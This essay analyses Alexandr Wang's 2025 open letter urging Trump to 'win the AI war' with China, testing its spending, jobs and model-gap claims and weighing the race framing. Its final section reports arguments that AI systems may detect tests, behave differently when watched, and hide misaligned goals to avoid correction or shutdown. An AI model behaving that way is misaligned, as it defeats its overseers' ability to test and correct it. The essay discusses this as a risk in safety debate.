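# Alexandr Wang's "America must win the AI war" letter to President Trump

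## What did the letter say, and where did it come from?

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, the technology executive Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." It pointed readers to an open letter on the website of Scale AI, the company Wang had co-founded and was then leading. In the letter, Wang treated China as the rival and set out five steps on artificial intelligence (AI) for the new administration to begin in its first 100 days. The steps concern federal spending, workforce rules, government data, energy and AI regulation, and none is specifically military.

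Wang, who turned 28 that week, had been a guest at the inauguration, along with Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He told the journalist Reed Albergotti, in *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (2025), that he had spent the weekend talking to people entering the government, including some cabinet secretaries. He said he wrote the letter because "they're listening."

### Wang and his company

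Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where American scientists designed the first atomic bomb and where both his parents worked as physicists at the national laboratory. He left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after his first year and started Scale in 2016. In *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, he said he chose the data business because OpenAI and DeepMind were working on algorithms and Nvidia on chips, but hardly anyone was working on data.

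Scale sells data that people have labelled or written to train AI systems. Its first customers made self-driving cars, and its workers labelled images to help the cars distinguish obstacles on the road from raindrops on the windscreen. Later the company turned to chatbots, whose answers its workers rate and correct. According to Semafor's *The 26-year-old CEO who became Washington's AI whisperer* (2023), about 240,000 people around the world earned money on Scale's labelling platform. By the time of the letter, investors valued the company at about $14 billion.

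The defence side was much smaller. In *Defense Contractor Scale AI Quietly Scrapped Deal With Chinese-Owned TikTok*, a February 2024 *Forbes* investigation, Jeans and Cai counted $90 million in public government contracts from 2020 to the third quarter of 2023. Scale spent $1.95 million on federal lobbying over the same period. By late 2023, the whole company was bringing in revenue at a rate of $750 million a year. Wang was writing to the president openly as a supplier, and he closed by offering Scale as "a partner" to the administration.

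### The terms

Wang attributes AI progress to three inputs: compute, algorithms and data. In testimony to a House committee in April 2025, Wang (2025) defined compute as the processing power that drives AI systems. Algorithms are the procedures that direct this power and turn data into a working model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. Data is what the model learns from. Wang often uses the phrase "AI-ready data", which means data that has been cleaned, labelled and stored so that AI systems can use it.

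In a 2024 ChinaTalk interview, *Scale's Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, Wang described how the inputs combine. Developers first train a very large network on nearly the whole public internet, using tens of thousands of chips. The result is clever but hard to use, so they refine it with expert-made examples and human ratings. Scale's product is used in this second stage. Wang argued that developers had already used nearly all the data on the internet, so further progress would depend on people producing new material.

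A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

### The five requests

Wang first urged the federal government to divide its AI investment more like the leading technology companies do. By his account, those companies put about 60% into compute, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, while the government puts roughly 90% into algorithms, in which he included academic and theoretical research. He then wanted the government to spend more than China's government does on putting AI to use, and he estimated China's spending at about ten times the American figure. He named no sum and no date. He also gave little reason for a government, which pays for basic science as well as working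 systems, to divide its budget as a company does, beyond the fact that American commercial AI was the best in the world.

Second, Wang asked for an interagency task force to immediately review "all relevant regulations" so that the AI workforce could flourish in the United States. He did not say which regulations he meant. In his April testimony, he was a little more specific, describing the work as training, fine-tuning and evaluating AI systems and asking for policies "flexible enough" to allow it. Scale pays contractors to do this work.

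Wang's third request is the only one that includes a year. He wrote that the US government is the world's largest producer of data but has not prepared that data for AI, and he asked for executive action requiring every federal agency to become fully AI-ready by 2027. Thirteen months earlier, in a written statement to a Senate forum on AI and national security, Wang (2023) wanted all Defense Department data AI-ready within ten years. He put the cost of the early work at $500 million for datasets across the federal government, including $300 million for defence. In the letter, he extended the requirement to every agency and brought the deadline forward by several years, but he included no budget and no test of whether an agency had complied.

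He asked the new National Energy Council to launch, within 100 days, an aggressive plan to produce the cheapest energy and electricity in the world. Data centres need a great deal of power, and he had said in the ChinaTalk interview that power, rather than chips, was the real bottleneck in the medium term. The letter contains no target for new capacity and no preference among fuels. He also told Albergotti that the government should cut red tape on new energy production.

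The last request concerned safety, which Wang ranked below American leadership in the same interview. He favoured regulating AI by sector and use, so that the agencies that already oversee medicine or finance would also oversee AI in those fields, and no single law would govern the technology as such. He later compared this to the way the government regulates hacking rather than laptops. The White House would direct agency heads to find out where existing rules cover AI and where they might need new ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards, would develop ways to test and evaluate AI systems.

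Wang wanted frontier models tested for "unforeseen risks", which means examining the model itself before anyone has settled on a use. This is in tension with the laptop principle, which does not cover what to do with the result. Wang did not address the tension, or say whether testing would be compulsory or what should happen to a model that failed.

Several of the requests are closely related to what Scale sells. As a data company, Scale would plainly benefit from more federal money for data, and it had also set up a laboratory for evaluating AI models. Albergotti called it a huge mistake to see Wang's ideas only as self-interested hype. He has a point, since cheap electricity and a larger compute budget would mostly benefit other firms. The overlap with Scale's business is still a reason to want evidence for the data requests from someone other than Wang.

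### What Wang left out

The letter does not mention export controls, the American rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Yet less than three months later, Wang told Congress that these controls had helped preserve the American lead in compute. The letter also does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Wang did not propose talks with China, even on accidents or military uses.

The letter's omission of AI lab security is stranger, because Wang had treated it as decisive. A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. He told ChinaTalk that a Google engineer had pasted company code into a notes application, exported it as a PDF and walked out with it. With private labs guarded this lightly, he said, "there's no way that the United States will win." If he was right, a government could carry out all five steps and still lose,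 because China could steal the better models that the extra compute and data produced.

Wang also did not explain what the "war" is, how it would end, or what he meant by "victory". The closest he came to stating a goal was to "maintain our lead against adversaries", which a country would have to do indefinitely.

### The essay of 2022

Wang first built an argument around the phrase "AI war" in *The AI War and How to Win It*, an essay he published on his Substack newsletter in November 2022. There he used the phrase much more literally, to mean a war between armed forces.

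Wang began by claiming that AI would decide future battles. He wrote that drones, AI-based targeting and portable missiles had allowed a smaller force to hold off Russia in Ukraine, and that fleets of cheap autonomous drones would in time turn aircraft carriers into "giant targets". He also predicted that AI would take over command, devising combat strategy, carrying it out and revising it during the fighting. He based this on machines' earlier victories at chess, go and poker, and on CICERO, an AI system that had reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and manipulation. He conceded that AI had not yet taken over command, but thought it would in less than ten years.

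The step from board games to war is the weakest in the essay. A machine can play a board game millions of times under fixed rules, which isn't possible with war. Wang also complained a few paragraphs later that the American military throws most of its data away. The claim about drones needs less extrapolation, since he could point to a war in progress.

Wang then argued that China had understood all this sooner. He pointed to its 2017 national AI plan, which treats AI as an opportunity for "leapfrog development" in military technology. He thought the United States would keep paying for ships and aircraft that the new weapons were about to make obsolete, while China, with less of an old defence industry to protect, would go straight to those weapons. As evidence, he cited figures on military AI spending, Chinese successes in image-recognition contests, China's use of facial recognition against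 the Uyghurs, and American defeats in wargames, though he admitted that the defeats had nothing to do with AI.

Wang saw a high risk that China would invade Taiwan within five years, and he cited the head of the US Navy for the possibility that it could happen as soon as 2023. If China invaded, the United States would have to fight with what it had at the time, so military AI that arrived later would be of no use. On this reasoning, "race" is a fair description, because the United States must be ready by a particular date, even though that date is unknown.

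Wang's remedy was "AI Overmatch", an overwhelming advantage in military AI, built on data. The United States has by far the largest fleet of military hardware, and every ship and aircraft carries sensors. If the Pentagon stored and prepared the data they record, it would have AI training material that no rival could match. Wang called this data supremacy and said that without it America would lose in the long run. He also wanted a ten-year plan to move 25% of the defence budget to "AI-enabled capabilities" by 2032. He put current spending on AI development at under 0.2% of the budget, but that figure is not comparable with the 25%, which would presumably include existing missiles with AI targeting added. He asked for a few large programmes, in fields such as battle planning and target recognition, and for AI training for commanders.

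Wang said in the essay that Scale worked with the Defense Department. He described Project Maven, which applies AI to military imagery, as still the department's largest AI programme, but did not mention that Scale had a contract on it. Jeans and Cai reported that the contract could be worth around $100 million over four years. They also found that in autumn 2022, the same season as the essay, Wang had pushed through a trial deal with TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, despite objections from some of his executives. Scale ended the deal within a month, after *Forbes* reported that ByteDance had planned to use the app to track the location of specific Americans. Wang says no data or money was exchanged.

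### The visit to China

Wang traces his views to a trip to China that one of Scale's investors arranged. In *Mobilizing AI's Infantry*, a 2023 *Forbes* profile carried by Magzter, he recalled that Chinese engineers gave impressive presentations in 2018 but avoided saying what the technology was for. "You could tell it was for no good," he said. He gave more detail at CSIS in 2025, saying that every AI company he had visited was working on facial recognition and surveillance, and that they were very good at it.

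The two versions are hard to reconcile. One describes engineers who were evasive about their purposes, while the other describes companies openly devoted to surveillance. According to Jeans and Cai, the tour also included ByteDance, which is best known for video apps. The dates differ too, since Wang told the House that he went in 2018 and the Senate forum that he went in 2019. These discrepancies give little reason to doubt that the trip took place or that it alarmed him. But his account is a visitor's impression, recalled years later by a man seeking defence contracts, and it is weak evidence of Chinese capabilities.

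### From weapons to the whole economy

For a while, Wang used "AI war" in its military sense. Wang (2023) opened his TED talk, *War, AI and the New Global Arms Race*, with swarms of lethal drones and told the audience that "in an AI war, everything boils down to data." His statement to the Senate forum that December was still mostly about the Pentagon, but it already included the request for datasets across the federal government. FedScoop's *Scale AI pushes Congress to take action on AI data, safety issues* describes another of his letters, to congressional leaders, with priorities on data, safety and definitions.

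The January 2025 letter left out the 2022 essay's references to drones, Taiwan and 25% of the defence budget. It replaced data supremacy with AI-ready agencies, and it applied the tenfold spending gap to government spending on AI adoption in general, whereas the essay had compared shares of two military budgets. It also added jobs, electricity prices and economic growth. The economic argument was not entirely new, since Wang had predicted in 2022 that the winner would dominate "economically and militarily" for 50 years, but nearly all the essay's evidence and every recommendation had concerned the armed forces.

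Scale's business had broadened in the same period. Its revenue roughly tripled between early 2022 and late 2023, mainly because AI companies wanted human feedback for their language models. A programme for the whole economy suited Scale better than one for the Pentagon alone, though the AI boom that followed ChatGPT would have led almost anyone to argue for a broader programme.

In the April testimony, Wang took the economic version further. He asked for a national reserve of government data, an AI agent programme at every agency within a year, a single federal standard in place of differing state laws, and more promotion of American AI abroad. Three weeks later, at CSIS, he talked about "agentic warfare" and Thunderforge, a Scale project that uses AI agents to help the US military plan operations.

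## Are the letter's factual claims right?

Wang gave no source for any figure in the letter. His claim about Chinese models holds up well against later measurements. His claims about government spending, which support his first request, are much weaker.

### The tenfold spending gap

Wang wrote that China's government "outspends our government by about 10 times on AI implementation and adoption." He did not say which years or agencies he meant, or what he counted as adoption. His 2022 essay also contains a tenfold figure, which compares the two countries' armed forces. There, unlike in the letter, he showed how he calculated it. Nothing in either document shows that one figure came from the other.

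In the essay, Wang wrote that the Chinese military spent between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion on AI in 2020, out of a budget of $178 billion, while the Pentagon spent between $800 million and $1.3 billion out of $693 billion. In dollars, China spent about twice as much. As a share of the military budget, China spent 0.9% to 1.5% and America 0.12% to 0.19%, a ratio of about eight. Wang rounded the shares and called the result "10x", adjusted for the size of each budget. The letter doesn't mention this adjustment, so most readers would take "outspends by about 10 times" to mean ten times as much money, which even Wang's own figures don't support.

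The essay's spending range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion matches the figures given by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) in *Harnessed Lightning*, a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They examined 18,354 public contracts for Chinese military equipment from 2020 and judged that 343 of them, or 1.9%, involved AI or autonomy. They applied that percentage to an estimated equipment budget of $86 billion, which gives $1.6 billion. This assumes that AI's share of the money equals its share of the contracts. The $2.7 billion comes from an earlier CSET study, which used different methods and estimated the most that China could have spent on defence-related AI research in 2018. Wang's range therefore combines a minimum for equipment purchases in 2020 with a maximum for research spending in 2018.

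There is a larger problem with the American side. Fedasiuk and colleagues counted autonomous systems in the Chinese total, and 121 of the 343 contracts concerned intelligent or autonomous vehicles. Their figure of $0.8–1.3 billion for the Pentagon leaves such systems out. They listed a further $1.7–3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems in the same sentence, and Wang did not include it. Adding it reverses the comparison in dollars:

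| | China's military | Pentagon | China to US, in dollars | China to US, as share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's essay | $1.6–2.7 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion | about 2 to 1 | about 8 to 1 |
| With US autonomous systems | $1.6–2.7 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion | about 0.6 to 1 | 2.2–2.5 to 1 |

The ratios compare low estimates with low estimates and high with high. Fedasiuk and colleagues themselves concluded that Chinese military spending on AI was "likely on par with that of the U.S. military."

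Some of the uncertainty favours Wang. The largest Chinese projects are probably secret, and a dollar's worth of yuan buys more in China than a dollar does in America. But China's official military budget leaves out several kinds of spending, so AI's true share of military spending is smaller than the essay implies.

For government spending beyond the military, the evidence is even weaker. The Next Web's *Why China's 'military AI budget' is irrelevant* (2019) quotes CSET researchers who estimated, with "low to moderate confidence", that China's public spending on AI research was a few billion dollars in 2018. That estimate covers research, but Wang was writing about adoption. In April 2025, Wang told a House committee that China spends billions of dollars a year on AI-ready data alone. He attributed this to Scale's own analysis but gave no citation for it. He also pointed to a 1.4 trillion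 yuan AI investment by the Bank of China, which is state-owned. Counting that as government spending could produce a very large ratio. The tenfold claim may be true on some broad definition, but Wang did not offer one, and the only comparison he worked through does not support it.

### How companies divide their money

Wang's 60/30/10 split of company spending among compute, data and algorithms has similar problems. He did not name a company or a year, or say where he put researchers' salaries, which are a large cost for any AI lab and could reasonably count as spending on algorithms.

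The 30% share for data looks high. A company that followed this formula would spend half as much on data as on compute. Wang told the House that Scale supplied Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and that its marketplace paid out nearly $500 million worldwide in 2024. *Huawei Horinger*, a profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, puts the capital cost of one Chinese data centre at $6.4 billion. The comparison is rough because a data centre lasts for years, Scale's payouts are less than its sales, and companies also license data, produce their own and buy from Scale's competitors. Still, companies' other spending on data would have to be many times larger than Scale's payouts for 30% to be right.

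Wang's figure of 90% for government spending on algorithms is harder to judge because he included academic and theoretical research. A university grant can pay for computing time and new datasets as well as theory, so counting the whole grant as "algorithms" would overstate the share spent on them.

Even if both splits are accurate, the government has little reason to copy the companies' priorities on compute, because the companies are already buying it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Federal purchases would add little to that. If Congress cut basic research to pay for them, it would be cutting work that companies have less reason to fund, since their competitors can use the published results too.

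Wang's case is stronger where the government needs something that companies cannot supply. Only the government can decide to open and prepare its own records, and agencies that handle secrets need compute they can trust. But these particular needs do not justify a 60/30/10 split.

Wang credited the formula with America's lead in commercial AI, but he did not give a comparison with companies that divided their money differently, so readers cannot tell whether the formula caused the lead.

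### How far behind are Chinese models?

Wang wrote in the letter that Chinese models were more than a year behind in 2023 but were no longer that far behind. In November 2022, however, he had estimated that China was "at most 1 year behind" on large language models. His evidence was GLM-130B, a Chinese model from August 2022 that outperformed GPT-3. But OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, so that result suggests a lag of about two years, which makes the letter's account more believable than his earlier estimate.

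It also agrees with the best long-run measurement, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to compare models over time by combining results from many tests into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap stayed between four and 14 months.

The letter was well timed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, released its V3 model in late December 2024 and R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, on 20 January 2025, the day before the letter. Wang did not name DeepSeek, but he wrote of "very powerful advances" in the previous month. R1 scores 139.3 on the index, between the scores Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024 (136.6) and its o1 from December (142.7), although the margins of error overlap. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth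 of the computation OpenAI had used for GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

In 2026, estimates of how far DeepSeek trailed the American frontier depended heavily on who chose the tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. Both estimates could have been made in good faith, because the model did nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on some well-known tests and much worse on tests that were not public. Both models scored 96% on one public mathematics test. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

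Unpublished tests deserve more weight here because developers cannot train on the answers or tune a model to do well on them. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the result, but it chose its tests in advance.

Other measurements make the gap look small. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May, after Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding. But a gap of a few points in test scores can still mean a lag of months, because scores bunch together when leading models get nearly every question right.

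Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, shows that the gap between American and Chinese models is uneven. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) noted that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and ranked third in an independent index of general ability. K3 did less well at hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), British and American government testers asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to 28.5.

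By late November, the expectation was that the gap might widen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. Wang was therefore right that the gap had fallen below a year, and it has apparently stayed there. America has not fallen behind on frontier models as a whole, though Wang described "falling and staying behind" only as a risk and gave no date.

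### The gap in compute

China is much further behind in compute. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated capacity equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI calculates that this is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

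Wang told the House in April 2025 that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers were quickly closing the gap in capability. Epoch AI later estimated that the gap in total output could widen. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of that kind of memory as China could supply in 2028, Epoch AI expects its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

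Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of the country's AI compute.

These figures weaken the letter's portrayal of a country neglecting compute. The federal government may have underspent, but the United States as a whole had a very large lead in compute. Yet China has stayed within months of the American frontier with a fraction of the hardware. Judging by R1, efficient training explains part of this.

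### Distillation

Another possible explanation is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers and uses them as training examples. This can save much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

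OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused DeepSeek of distilling their models. Even if both companies are right, the accusations do not show how much of China's progress came from distillation, because a lab can train on another model's answers and still have good methods of its own.

How much Chinese labs depend on answers from American models matters for Wang's argument. If they depend mainly on those answers, they can follow closely but will struggle to take the lead, and better protection of American models would do more than another round of federal spending. If they depend mainly on their own methods, they could keep improving without access to American models. The test results so far fit either account, because a model trained on another's answers might do worse on unfamiliar problems, as DeepSeek V4 did, but so might a model whose developers had concentrated on well-known tests.

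The crackdown on distillation that Ahmed describes could provide better evidence if Chinese progress slows. Even then, it would be hard to separate its effect from that of chip export controls, which are constraining the same labs at the same time.

### Fifty million jobs and $15.7 trillion

To support his workforce request, Wang wrote that AI could create up to 50 million jobs and add up to $15.7 trillion to global output by 2030. Both numbers match forecasts from 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released.

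The jobs figure appears in *Jobs lost, jobs gained* (Manyika, Lund and colleagues, 2017), a McKinsey study of automation. The researchers estimated that developing and deploying technology could create 20 million to 50 million jobs worldwide by 2030. That estimate covers technology in general, with about half of the spending going to information-technology services. If this was Wang's source, he took the top of the range and credited all of it to AI. He also left out the study's estimate that automation could displace 400 million to 800 million people, who would need to find new work. The researchers did expect enough new jobs to offset these losses in most scenarios, but mainly because of rising incomes, ageing populations and investment.

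The output figure matches PwC's *Sizing the prize*, which estimated that world output in 2030 would be up to 14% higher with AI than without it. The $15.7 trillion is the extra output in that year alone, at 2016 prices. PwC called it the potential size of an "economic prize" and cautioned against reading it as a growth forecast. PwC assigned $7.0 trillion of it to China and $3.7 trillion to North America, so Wang was encouraging the president with an estimate in which China gains almost twice as much as North America.

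Neither study is good evidence of how many jobs America would get, or whether a review of workforce rules would bring them there. The forecasts could also be too low, because economists made them before anyone had seen what current models can do.

### Scale's interest in the figures

Scale supplied AI labs and the Pentagon, so it stood to gain if the government came to treat data as the neglected part of AI. In his April testimony, Wang called for tax credits or other incentives for AI-ready data and said "the country that wins on data will almost certainly win the AI race." He also said China was ahead on data, which would make the United States' need for Scale's product more urgent.

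Wang's commercial interest doesn't make his claims wrong, and his work with rival labs gave him a view of their spending that few outsiders had. His claim about Chinese models was correct, though it also served Scale's interests. But the 30% share for data is a supplier's estimate of how much customers spend on what it sells. The government would need the companies' own accounts before using that figure to divide a budget.

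## Is "war" the right description, and should America try to win it?

On 23 February 2025, a month after the letter appeared, Felix Salmon of Axios interviewed Wang at Web Summit Qatar, a technology conference in Doha. According to TRT World's *America's AI war* (2025), Salmon asked, "What exactly is America fighting for?" Wang replied that nearly every country and company would build its AI on either an American or a Chinese stack of chips, software and models. He said the critical question was which ideologies were "baked into the technology," according to Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025).

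TRT World, a Turkish state broadcaster with little sympathy for Wang, reported that he had sidestepped the question. That is a little unfair, because he did answer it, but he described a competition for customers and influence, which few people would call a war. Salmon then brought up Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance. If either government might read the data on its own country's technology, he asked, did a country in the Middle East, Europe or Africa really have a good option? Wang answered that American technology was better and closer to the values of free speech.

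Salmon also asked the audience to raise their hands if they agreed that America must win the AI war. TRT World counted two hands, and Axios reported fewer than half a dozen. Nearly everyone else who voted disagreed.

The show of hands is weaker evidence than a poll, because the people in the room had chosen to attend, could see how their neighbours voted, and were asked about two claims at once, that there is a war and that America must win it. Someone who would much rather use American AI than Chinese AI might still have objected to the word "war". The vote is also no evidence of opinion in America, or of whether Wang is right. But it is awkward for his argument about technology stacks, because he was talking to people from the countries he expects to choose between them. Still, Qatar signed a five-year agreement with Scale on the same day, so a government can evidently buy American AI without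 much local enthusiasm for the slogan.

### The case for trying to win

The most direct argument for the race framing is military. AI that can find targets, plan operations or break into computer networks would help any armed force. As Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts, Wang told a House Armed Services subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into war-fighting fastest and most effectively wins. (He also said there that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, a much smaller multiple than the letter's ten.)

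A more ambitious version relies on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing but explains how a country might gain such a lead. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation would help build the next, and progress could speed up so much that a lead of a few months becomes enormous. Some analysts fear that the leader's AI could then locate a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that nothing gets through. The rival would still have nuclear weapons but could no longer deter anyone with them. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks the rival could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

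If such a lead is possible, it matters who holds it. China's government already uses facial recognition against the Uyghurs, and more capable AI would make surveillance and coercion easier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that year that a group of allied countries should develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips.

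Another argument for alarming language is that it gets results. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. Sacks meant this as a criticism, but someone who thinks the government is moving too slowly could see it as a reason to use such language. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defence companies were warning about China.

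Wang told Albergotti in January 2025 that American leadership, not safety, was "the number one goal". That ranking makes sense if losing to China would be worse than an AI disaster, or if an American lead would make a disaster less likely.

But these arguments support different policies. The military argument is a reason to spend more on defence AI, which is not among the letter's five requests. The argument about technology stacks is a reason to sell good products abroad, and the United States and China can both do that for decades without either winning. Only a decisive strategic advantage would end the contest, and Wang did not appeal to one in the letter.

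### Is China in the same race?

Yi-Ling Liu's Transformer article opens with Wang's advertisement. The article is based on *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim on how technology companies have used the story of a race with China to get the policies they want.

Liu traces the lobbying back to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let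 China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 proposals to the Trump administration mention China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data. Scale received a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and its former managing director Michael Kratsios became one of Trump's senior technology appointees.

This is good evidence that companies benefit from the race framing and use it for purposes that have little to do with China. It is weaker evidence that the framing is false, since a company can profit from a true warning. Companies seeking contracts were also not the only source of the fear. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI came to focus on China. Liu adds that the foundation Open Philanthropy funded two of the research organisations that shaped the Biden administration's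 policy. Liu discloses that Open Philanthropy is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the article, so Liu is criticising people close to the publisher's funder.

Liu's evidence about Chinese policy bears more directly on whether there is a race. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It is mainly a plan to use AI across industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention general AI, but only says that China will "explore development paths" towards it. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's compute, which Liu considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI.

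Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a related claim that the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies.

However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Liu replies that they invest far less than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Chinese labs have stayed within months of the American frontier despite having much less compute, so a small budget does not show that a lab is far behind or unserious.

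Liu's evidence about AGI does little to weaken the military argument of Wang's 2022 essay, because China's armed forces do not need AGI to use autonomous vehicles or targeting software. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that the Chinese military was buying such systems in 2020.

China's published plans show only what its leaders were willing to announce, and they might change course and pursue superintelligence in earnest if they thought the United States was about to get it. This is a reason for caution about the evidence, but it also counts against Wang's slogan. If American racing would persuade China to race, telling the president that America must win an AI war could help bring about the contest Wang wanted America to win.

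The evidence supports a narrower claim than Wang's. The two countries compete in military technology and commercial AI, and Chinese companies hope to build AGI, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. Graylin similarly argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the competition is real but the story of a decisive race to AGI needs a closer look. American policy has also been inconsistent with that story. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips.

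### How a race could make AI less safe

Rendall and colleagues argue that even if there is a race and America can win it, the outcome could still be bad for Americans, because racing raises the risk of losing control of AI. Two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already made much of this case in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025).

Their argument starts with a problem in training AI systems. Developers reward a system for what it does, but they largely cannot see why it does it. A system that aims to help and one that aims only for a high score may behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. Testing catches some of these differences, but frontier models can often detect a test and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A very capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to hide them, since its developers would otherwise correct it or switch it off.

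Solving this takes time, and a race reduces the time available. Building AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so a developer who fears coming second is tempted to move researchers and compute from safety work to making the model more capable. Secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders cannot point out mistakes in work they cannot see. The two countries also become less willing to do safety research together. Even careful developers feel the pressure if they believe the winner will dominate everyone else. If most of them hold back anyway, the least cautious one may still decide the outcome, because one uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

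Governments can also relax their rules to compete. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a statement from a congressional hearing that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style regulation. After the letter, Wang and two co-authors warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

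Whether such a gamble is reasonable depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with losing control of AI, and on how much racing changes the chance of each. Suppose an official thinks a Chinese victory would be half as bad as losing control, and that slowing down would raise China's chance of victory by 20 percentage points. The official should then accept up to 10 extra percentage points of risk of losing control to keep racing. If a Chinese victory would be only a tenth as bad, the limit falls to two points. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but these are opinions, and they don't measure how much racing adds to the danger.

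If America slowed down alone, however, it could hand the lead to someone less careful. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Aschenbrenner went further, arguing that a lead is good for safety because the leader can "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the critical moment to make sure its systems are under control.

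A lead helps in this way only if the leader uses it up, and the United States has had a lead of only months. The country would also need a government willing to stop and give up its advantage just when that advantage seemed most valuable, which would be difficult for a government that shared Wang's view of "the number one goal". Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not attack before America had finished. They warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home.

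The reply is also weaker if Chinese labs make most of their progress by distilling American models. Slower progress at the American frontier would then slow them too, so America would lose less of its lead by being cautious.

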